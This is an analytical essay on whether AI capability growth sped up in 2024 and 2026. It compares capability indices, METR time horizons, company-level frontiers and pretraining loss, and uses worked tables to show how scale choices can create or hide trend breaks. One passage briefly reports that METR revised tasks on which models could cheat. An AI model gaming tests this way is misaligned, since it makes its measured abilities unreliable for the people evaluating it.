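Suppose seven models come out six months apart, each better than the last by the same amount. Scale A gives 5 points for each improvement. Scale B also gives 5 points up to a score of 115, but 10 points above that.

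| Months since the first model | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 105 | 105 |
| 12 | 110 | 110 |
| 18 | 115 | 115 |
| 24 | 120 | 125 |
| 30 | 125 | 135 |
| 36 | 130 | 145 |

Both scales rank the models identically, and their values correlate at 0.99. But progress on scale A is a steady 10 points a year, while on scale B it doubles to 20 points a year after month 18. More models or more precise scores would only make the bend on scale B clearer. Break tests only rule out noise, so they can't show whether a bend comes from a stretched scale.

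Lizka's essay on the Y-axis problem applies this objection to single benchmarks. The makers of a benchmark choose its tasks, and if they include many similar ones, more of the score depends on that level of difficulty. If 60 of 300 mathematics problems require the same skill, a model that acquires it gains 20 percentage points at once. Lizka doubts that merging benchmarks fixes this, because the same habits and incentives shape many of them. In that view, 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. Under the formula for averaging correlated noise, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.3 between benchmarks.

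### Where a stitched index gets its spacing

In a stitched index such as the ECI, the spacing between models depends on the S-curve that links capability to scores. Going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts about as much as going from 88% to 95% under a logistic curve, but about three times as much under a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues did not report whether the 2024 break is the same size under both shapes, which fit their data about equally well.

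A stitched index also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores mostly determine the order of the models and provide little information about the distances between them. Critics of capability charts compare this to a known problem in education, where linking school tests for different ages can show pupils' progress speeding up or slowing down, depending on the linking method.

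The choice of curve probably has little effect on the overall trend. Models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so a chart of the ranks looks similar. However, scales A and B correlate even more closely with each other, and only one of them has a break, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a break that comes from the scale.

### New benchmarks that suit new models

Many of the benchmarks that appeared around 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers of reasoning models were trying to improve. The index may therefore have started to measure a different mix of skills at about the time its slope changed.

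If knowledge scores rise by a steady 10 points a year and reasoning scores by a steady 20, an index can still appear to speed up when its benchmarks change. With old benchmarks that give knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20%, the index rises by 12 points a year. With new ones that reverse those weights, it rises by 18, so progress appears to be 50% faster.

Stitching can remove this error, depending on which models were tested on both the old and new benchmarks. If those models came out a year apart, they differ by 12 points on the old benchmarks and 18 on the new ones. The fit then treats the new benchmarks as 1.5 times as steep and divides later gains by 1.5, which gives a steady 12 points a year. If the models came out together and differ only in size, they may differ by the same amount in both skills. The fit then makes no correction, and the false acceleration remains.

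Critics report that benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones in the fitted index, and see this as a sign that the mixture changed. But a successful correction would also produce higher steepness, so the difference doesn't show that the index exaggerates recent progress.

The fit's penalty on large values is more worrying. Without it, the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the penalty holds it at 1.5, the index overstates gains on the newer benchmarks by a third. A true acceleration of about 1.5 times would then look like the 1.95 times that Ho and colleagues found. The penalty also lowers the highest capability estimates, which has the opposite effect. Researchers would have to refit the index without the penalty and repeat the break test to learn the net effect.

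### Whether time horizons have the same fault

METR's time horizons, which are based on a separate set of tasks, also began growing faster around 2024. The same critics suspect that this apparent confirmation of the break has a similar fault. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are short software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs from another collection. The raw percentage of tasks that models solve also starts to rise faster near 25%, where the short tasks run out and the longer ones begin.

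Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because they have many steps. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. On the logit scale, the gain is 0.75 for a single step and 1.40 for all 20. A method that assumes the same steepness for both kinds of task would therefore overstate progress on the longer ones.

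METR fits one curve per model across short and long tasks, so a closer fit to one group can mean a worse fit to the other. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) acknowledges that, as a side effect, a model's estimated 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time. Critics found a similar oddity in the 50% horizon, which dropped by about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.6 when they changed the data so that the model passed every short task.

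If both series bend because harder and more selective tests became dominant at about the same time, their agreement is weak evidence about AI progress. This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct check would estimate the break using only METR's longer tasks. METR's original estimate of the growth rate without the shortest tasks was close to the long-run rate, but it treats 2023 to 2025 as a single period, so it can't show whether the 2024 break remains when those tasks are excluded.

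### Human time and difficulty for AI

Time horizons measure tasks by human working time, a unit usually defended on the grounds that it exists independently of AI models. Even so, doubling the human time may not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, tests whether it does.

METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted the data with a flexible curve that can flatten but never fall. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their method predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which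 fall within the curve's nearly flat stretch from about 2 to 30 minutes.

A simplified example shows how this could affect a trend. Suppose models improve steadily, and their horizon doubles every six months except when they cross the flat stretch, where it rises from 2 minutes to 32 in six months. The last column shows what a straight-line method would give if it matched the first and last values.

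| Months | True horizon | Horizon by the straight-line method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 1 minute | 1.4 minutes |
| 12 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 18 | 32 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 24 | 64 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 30 | 128 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 36 | 256 minutes | 256 minutes |

The true horizon jumps in the second year, although the models improve at the same rate throughout. An analyst who stopped at month 18 would report a dramatic acceleration. By month 36, the horizon would clearly be doubling at its old rate again, so the flat stretch shifts the level of the trend without permanently changing its slope. The straight-line method shows no break because it spreads the jump evenly over the three years.

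METR's published chart is more like the last column. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities explain 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and they match METR's chart more closely than the corrected horizons do. The flat stretch is therefore unlikely to have caused much of the 2024 acceleration in METR's chart. Some distortion is still possible, because in a seven-model series like the one on scales A and B, a match of 99.6% would allow a bend of almost 30%.

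This result supports the case for a real break but weakens the claim that METR's chart has a natural unit. The published horizons are close to ability scores labelled in minutes, and their spacing depends on a logistic curve, as the ECI's does. Agreement between the two series still shows that models began improving faster on two different collections of tasks, but not that they did so on two independent kinds of scale. The study also uses the same curve steepness for every task, so it can't test whether longer tasks separate models more sharply.

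### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10% but widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, because averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long a task took the whole group.

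The estimated size of the break can change even if the overall doubling time is stable, because it depends on the ratio of two slopes. In METR's early figures, the doubling time appeared to fall from seven months to four, an acceleration of 1.75 times. If the measured pace were 10% too low before the break and 10% too high after it, the true acceleration would be about 1.4 times. The errors would have to be in opposite directions, which could happen if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people in the later part of the range.

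METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical method lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. In a two-year series with a doubling time of four months, lowering only the last value by that much would lengthen the doubling time to 4.2 months, which is far too small a change to remove a near-doubling of the pace.

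The definition of the horizon matters much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. On the same data and over the same period, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon. Because people's reliability also falls as tasks get longer, the new definition may stretch some parts of the scale more than others. That could change the ratio of the slopes before and after a break, whereas multiplying every slope by the same factor would not.

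A bend in a fitted line is also just one of several shapes of growth that fit the same data. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four statistical models fitted METR's results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Whether other benchmarks would give the same break

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks. They dropped a random share of the benchmarks, refitted the index and calculated the average yearly gain. Over 100 repetitions, the median gain was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

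These figures describe a single slope for the whole period. A subset with an average slope of 0.54 could show a sharp acceleration in 2024, a mild one or none. To test the break, the researchers would have to fit two lines to each of the 100 series and report how much the break date and the ratio of the slopes varied. Random subsets also tend to preserve a bias that most of the benchmarks share, because dropping a third of them at random leaves the balance between mathematics, programming and other subjects roughly unchanged.

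Ho and colleagues' test for targeted training has a similar limit. They found an advantage of 0.12 units, which was not statistically significant. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to compare groups of similar difficulty, but this means the test can't show whether targeted training became more common at the time of the break. A constant advantage would not change the slopes. But if the advantage had grown from zero to 0.12 in the year after April 2024, it would account for about a third of the increase in the yearly gain, from 0.352 to 0.689.

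The mix of subjects is a larger concern. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and programming is also well represented. Suppose all subjects had been progressing at the same rate, and then progress in these three, with 60% of the weight, became 2.5 times as fast while the rest continued at the old pace. The index would then rise 1.9 times as fast as before. That break would be real, but it wouldn't show that AI capabilities as a whole had accelerated.

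The index treats each benchmark as one unit, so near-duplicates, such as several competition-mathematics benchmarks, increase this imbalance. An index could limit the imbalance by giving each subject a fixed share of the weight, but someone would have to choose the shares.

New data also change existing estimates. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, their estimate for GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62 and their estimate for GPT-5 fell from 2.65 to 2.61, which shrank the gap between them by about 6%. The gaps from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 shrank by almost the same proportion. Such a revision changes the overall slope but has little effect on a ratio of slopes within the period.

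In that analysis, the estimated acceleration therefore fell from 1.95 to 1.7 times mainly because the earlier models themselves gave the first line a different starting point. This is their only robustness check that measures the break directly. The acceleration still appeared, though the early data are sparse.

METR has also changed its tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. These corrections improve the measure. METR also reran models from 2023 onward on the revised set, which keeps the revision from creating a break on the day it takes effect.

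### How a real break could be told from a stretched scale

One reply to the objection is to tie the scale to something outside AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from AI results and calibrates it to human completion times, so researchers can predict human times for new benchmarks without timing people on each one. This could extend METR's unit to many more subjects. But where the link between human time and difficulty is uneven, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, the calibration must reproduce that unevenness or the new scale will also be distorted.

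An anchor also has to predict which tasks are hard for AI models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded benchmarks on which human time predicted success too weakly. For benchmarks with only a total score, METR assumed that success falls as human time rises, with the same average steepness as on its own software tasks. If the true fall were twice as steep, the estimated horizon would grow about twice as fast as it should. The error would affect the slopes before and after a break equally, but it would make the pace hard to compare across subjects.

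Similar trends across subjects are also less independent than they look. In a discussion at Transformer, an AI news site, the critic who wrote the essay *Against the METR Graph* objected that many of the human times in METR's comparison are guesses by the people who labeled the tasks. The tasks are also unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks.

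An analyst could also defend a stitched index by testing whether it predicts held-back scores. This test can show that the index ranks models well and that its S-curve fits, but it can't prove that the steps are equal. If the analyst stretched scale A into scale B and redrew every benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same. Predictions can support one spacing over another only if the analyst requires a simple curve of the same shape for every benchmark.

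A break is more convincing if it appears on scales with different weaknesses. The ECI and METR's horizons meet this condition only partly, because they use similar statistics and both emphasize programming and reasoning. WeirdML gives a different result, with slower growth after September 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model to estimate how long the benchmark's machine-learning tasks would take people, and fits a single doubling time of 4.8 months. However, the horizon doubled every 3.8 months on average between GPT-4 in June 2023 (about 24 minutes) and o1-preview in September 2024 (6.2 hours), then every 6.5 months until Claude Opus 4.6 reached 37.7 hours in February 2026.

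On this scale, growth slowed after the first reasoning model. Even if o1-preview's horizon was 4.2 hours, the bottom of its 95% interval, the doubling time lengthened from 4.4 months to 5.4. The first period includes any jump that reasoning models brought, so the comparison doesn't rule out a one-time jump in 2024. But it doesn't support a lasting increase in pace, and it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that a straight line predicted WeirdML scores best.

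Rescaling the scores doesn't change when models set records, as long as it keeps the models in the same order. Records on the ECI became much more frequent after GPT-4's year in the lead. However, the number of records depends on how companies schedule their releases. A company that splits one large upgrade into ten releases may set ten records instead of one.

It would be more informative to compare the frontier with models that trail it, such as smaller models or those from companies about a year behind. If the scale is stretched above a certain level, every group of models will seem to speed up when it reaches that level, whatever the date. If AI development itself sped up in 2024, groups at different levels should speed up at about the same time. The test would be imperfect because trailing companies often adopt new training methods late, which can also delay their acceleration.

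The frontier of ordinary models sped up at nearly the same date and level as the overall frontier, which would fit either a stretched scale or a real change of pace.

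## When does an index hide a break that a narrower measure shows?

An index can also stay on its old trend when only one skill, company or training stage speeds up. The ECI combines many skills into one score per model, its frontier follows whichever company is ahead, and benchmark scores reflect all stages of a model's training together. A narrower measure may clearly show a change that has little or no effect on the index.

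### One number for many skills

Summarizing each model with a single score assumes that models differ mainly in overall capability. Researchers can check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second combination that explains the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component was general capability, and Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the second. Two models with the same index value can therefore have different strengths.

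Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this assumption in two ways on the same data and got opposite answers. The data came from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. It included scores on all 12 for 96 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting.

In one test, the four work benchmarks did not form a group of their own once the variation that all benchmarks share was removed. The first component explained 79.4% of the variation in scores, and a comparison with random data supported only one factor.

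In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining 11, using either one factor or three. On the work benchmarks, using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Because Zhu scaled every benchmark to a variance of 1, the gain is less than 4% of the variation. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, but the advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. Many of the 96 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they provide less evidence than 96 separate models would. The extra dimensions are probably real but small.

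But neither test measures the pace of progress. The first component is dominant partly because newer models are better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the trend over time reduced that factor's share of the variation common to all benchmarks from 74.5% to about 60%.

Two skills can pass a statistical test for measuring a single dimension even if only one of them speeds up. For example, over ten successive models, one skill might rise by 1 unit per model throughout, while the other rises by 1 unit per model up to the fifth and by 2 units after that. The two skills would still correlate at 0.99, and a single component would explain more than 99% of the variation. An index that passes such a test could therefore hide a doubling of pace in one of its skills.

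Krakauer repeated the component analysis for separate periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Reasoning models may have pulled ahead in some skills and not in others. But with only four models, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variation even if scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated, so the drop could reflect either a second dimension or noise.

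An index dilutes a break that occurs in only a few of its benchmarks, but opposite breaks can cancel out completely. In the table, an index averages two skills, mathematics and software engineering, that both rise by 14 points in the first year. The developers then move people and computing power from mathematics to software engineering.

| Year | Mathematics | Software engineering | Index | Gap between the skills |
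|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1 | 164 | 164 | 164 | 0 |
| 2 | 172 | 184 | 178 | 12 |
| 3 | 180 | 204 | 192 | 24 |

If progress in software engineering speeds up from 14 to 20 points a year while progress in mathematics slows from 14 to 8, an index that weights the two equally still rises by 14 points a year. No test could find a break in that index, even without noise. The only sign of the change is the growing gap between the two skills, which an index with one value per model doesn't record. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering would show the gap, but each uses fewer benchmarks than the general score, so it is noisier.

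An index also can't measure a skill that none of its benchmarks test. If a company's next model were much better at real research projects but improved only as expected on benchmarks, the index would show no break. To detect the change, someone would have to grade the same kind of work over several generations of models.

### A frontier with changing leaders

The frontier can also hide a break because it ignores every company except the leader. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist split the ECI frontier by company and concluded that the 2024 break was really in OpenAI's trend. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the others and set most of the records for a while, so the industry's trend nearly matched OpenAI's.

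By this account, Anthropic's models began improving roughly twice as fast in late 2025, with no speedup in 2024. The change is visible in the public ECI without Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, so it was also faster after both, and it eventually took the lead.

The table illustrates this with two companies. Company A speeds up from 6 to 12 points a year after year 1, and company B from 10 to 20 after year 2.

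| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Frontier's gain in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 112 | 120 | – |
| 1 | 126 | 122 | 126 | 6 |
| 2 | 138 | 132 | 138 | 12 |
| 3 | 150 | 152 | 152 | 14 |
| 4 | 162 | 172 | 172 | 20 |

Company B's break does not show in the frontier until B overtakes A nine months later, so an analyst would date it too late. By year 4, the frontier is rising more than three times as fast as at the start, although neither company has more than doubled its pace. The analyst might conclude that the whole industry had accelerated twice and look for two causes.

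In reality the lead changes hands often, so a line through the frontier joins parts of several companies' trends.

The distinction affects how to explain the recent speed-up. nostalgebraist argues that if each company sped up once, Anthropic's break may simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got earlier. AI assistance with research then wouldn't be needed to explain Anthropic's break, and it can't explain the 2024 break because AI agents were still too weak. This conflicts with METR's view that such assistance was probably the main cause of the recent speed-up.

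Anthropic's published AECI scores put both companies' models on one scale, so we can use them to roughly test the argument. The values in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's December article.

| Company | From | To | AECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o3 (April 2025) | 127 to 149 | 24 |
| OpenAI | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 149 to 176.4 | 17 |
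| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 130 to 140.5 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | 140.5 to 174.6 | 23 |

The scores fit the main pattern, in which OpenAI improved faster than Anthropic until spring 2025 and Anthropic has improved faster since. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was 8.5 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 179.4, three points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of that lead may come from testing, because Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in public ones.

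A doubling of Anthropic's rate of improvement in late 2025 also fits these few scores, but isn't needed to explain them. If Anthropic had continued at 15 points a year until the end of November 2025, it would have needed about 30 points a year after that to reach Fable 5.1's score. A steady 23 points a year from the February 2025 model would reach the same score.

Some of Anthropic's results fit the argument less well. Its models gained 2.9 points in the four months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6 points in the next four, which ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model. Anthropic seems to have had a jump from reasoning in early 2025, well before the proposed break. The jump and the later break could both be real if the company first used reinforcement learning on a small scale and greatly expanded it later. The jump may also be noise, since each score is uncertain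 by several points.

The change in 2024 was also not limited to OpenAI. On the public ECI, Claude models rose from 126.5 points in February 2024 to 134.3 in October, a pace of about 12 points a year, which is close to the frontier's pace after the 2024 break. Anthropic's progress in 2023 would show whether it had sped up or was already moving that fast. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had gained only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, so any later acceleration would look large.

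Splitting the data by company also makes each break harder to establish. With seven record-setting models from one company, a second line has to reduce the RSS by 43% to lower the BIC, compared with 28% for the industry's 17 records. nostalgebraist describes the data as sparse and noisy. Google DeepMind's models could still provide a further test. If the cause is a training method that companies adopted at different times, these models should show a single speed-up of their own at about the time the company began using reinforcement learning on a large scale.

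### Pretraining and later training

Benchmarks measure finished models. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. It is the average

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln(pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gave the right token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. As Kaplan puts it, loss measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

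In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. METR has since estimated the speed-up at 4 to 10 times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

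The 2024 acceleration is almost invisible in the same data. The table shows the losses and AECI scores of five OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them from Kaplan's charts.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

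From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002, which is about a month's progress at the slow pace of those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the AECI gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

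Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed the 2024 break.

In 2026, according to Techkoll, OpenAI's loss had a trend break that appeared in neither the ECI nor METR's capability index. Three METR researchers have suggested an explanation in a short research note. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long answer to reason, try things and correct themselves. Both indices let models write at length, so progress in either ability raises the score. For example, an index would rise by 14 points a year if pretraining added 2 points and better use of long answers added 12. It would still rise by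 14 if those contributions changed to 8 and 6. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and such notes get less review than its research reports.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that something of this kind happened. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both non-reasoning models, the loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have raised the score by about 50 points, but it rose by only 27. Perhaps later training added less than before, or better pretraining helps reasoning models less than non-reasoning ones. GPT-4.5 may also have benefited from improvements after pretraining, which would make the rate of 10 points for 0.028 too high. Finally, the loss may overstate the change.

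### How far to trust the break in loss

Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o. If the new one divides the test code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token is about 5% higher, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. At a loss of 0.9, that adds about 0.045, enough to hide two years of progress at the pre-2026 pace.

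Correcting for such an effect would make the early line steeper and reduce the acceleration from about 7 times to roughly 4. Unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, the correction would not affect the almost flat stretch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 or the fall after it, so the break would remain.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. All models predict the same text, so an unusually hard or easy passage affects all of them, and its effect partly cancels out in comparisons between them. A bigger weakness may be that the test consists only of OpenAI's code. If the company began pretraining its models on more code in 2026, loss on this test would fall faster than loss on other text.

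The loss scale has no natural unit either. Even a perfect model can't predict all of a text, so loss has a floor, and reductions should get harder near it. This would make the acceleration in 2026 more impressive than the raw slopes suggest. But it also means that loss falling seven times as fast doesn't imply that capability grew seven times as fast.

Even if the measurements are right, the break may be a recovery from a slump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. By this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and used computing power it had not yet used for a large training run. Ordinary human research could have produced all of this.

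If OpenAI was recovering from a stall, the change would be more like a level shift than a lasting change of slope. Over the stall and the recovery together, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times the rate before 2026 rather than seven times. Results from later models can show whether the faster rate lasts, because a recovery ends once the company has caught up. It showed no sign of ending by November 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

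Data from a second company, Anthropic, help too. Its loss, measured on a different text, fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.04 a year. Part of this doubling arises because released models are plotted by release date, while unreleased models enter the chart earlier than they would after a public launch.

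According to Techkoll, METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. It attributes part of the contrast to the period before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's explanation, since a company that had not stalled would have less to recover. The AECI also sped up at Anthropic, so the two measures agree better there than at OpenAI.

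### Abrupt gains under a smooth average

Loss is an average over every token in a text, so it can hide changes in the same way as an index. Suppose an ability matters for only one token in a thousand. If a model suddenly acquires it during training and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.004. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, the average fell by that much about every two months without any such sudden gain.

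Researchers who study the inside of neural networks call these sudden changes phase transitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys methods for detecting them and internal signs that may precede them. Its case study is the induction head, a part of the network that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Repeated patterns are so common that learning to continue them can leave a visible bump in the average loss, but a rarer ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, might leave none.

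A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show when a particular ability will appear. Mowshowitz quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. To find out whether a model has acquired a dangerous skill, a developer has to test for it directly, and repeat the test during training if the skill could appear between releases.

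## What did Anthropic's own index show in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic used its index, the AECI, to check whether AI was speeding up its own research. The index jumped in April because of a single model. By November, a longer series that included unreleased models had been rising for about a year at almost twice its earlier rate. The scores behind this finding are largely public, but most of the evidence about what caused the faster rise is not public.

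### How Anthropic builds the index

Anthropic's tests of AI research skills were close to saturation by the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, as wunan noted on the forum LessWrong. The company also surveyed employees who used the model heavily. The median respondent said it doubled their productivity, and the mean estimate was more than a tripling.

Staff surveys like Anthropic's are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticized the survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended adding other evidence that could give earlier warning.

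An index doesn't depend on employees' impressions, and it saturates later than a single test. Like the ECI, Anthropic's index (the AECI) uses item response theory. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, combined with Epoch AI's public data, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. AECI and ECI values are not comparable because few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones. Outsiders can't check how hard the internal benchmarks are or whether Anthropic trains its models to do well on them.

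Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two lines to its models' scores over time and dividing the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 matters under the company's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The July 2026 version has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Anthropic reaches if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

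### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Until then, the AECI scores of Anthropic's best models had followed a nearly straight line. In the system card, Anthropic estimated how much the trend had accelerated, using two possible break dates.

| Break placed at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
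| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

One ratio is just below 2 and the other is more than twice that, so the choice of date decides whether progress had doubled.

The second estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only record-setting model after Opus 4.6, which was announced 61 days earlier. If Mythos Preview's true score were 2 points lower, the slope after the break would fall by 12 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.5, two models determine the new slope over a longer period, so the same error would change it by only about 4 points a year. The slope after Opus 4.6 would also double if Mythos Preview had been ready a month before its announcement, because the same gain would have taken half the time.

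Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, also suggests a lower figure, 3.5 times the old pace rather than 4.28. It puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, which rose 13.6 points a year. That trend would have added 2.3 points in the 61 days after Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview was about 8 points above the trend line's value at Opus 4.6, a rate of 48 points a year. The figures may differ because Anthropic refitted the scores or used different dates. A standard break test would have excluded a break this close to the end of the series.

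Anthropic attributed the jump to the work of its human researchers but didn't say what they had done differently.

### One large model, then an ordinary one

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars. Mythos Preview is probably the larger model, because it belongs to a new tier above Opus that leaked information described as larger. A company that starts training larger models can get a one-time gain without improving any faster afterwards. At the old pace, a gain of 5.8 points would take about five months.

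Opus models should have stayed on the old trend if the jump came only from size, but risen steadily above it if Anthropic's research as a whole had sped up. The table shows how far above the old trend an Opus model would be in each case.

| Explanation | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | An Opus model at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same pace | 0 points | 0 points |
| Pace doubled at Opus 4.6 | 2.6 points | 8.8 points |
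| Pace doubled at Opus 4.5 | 5.3 points | 11.6 points |

Opus 4.7's score fits the first explanation best, but it is only 1.6 points below the second prediction, and each score is uncertain by several points. The score is stronger evidence against a doubling that began in November. It can't show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Opus 4.7 was announced only nine days after Mythos Preview and had little time to benefit. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's answers, a method called distillation, that may have kept Opus 4.7 on trend.

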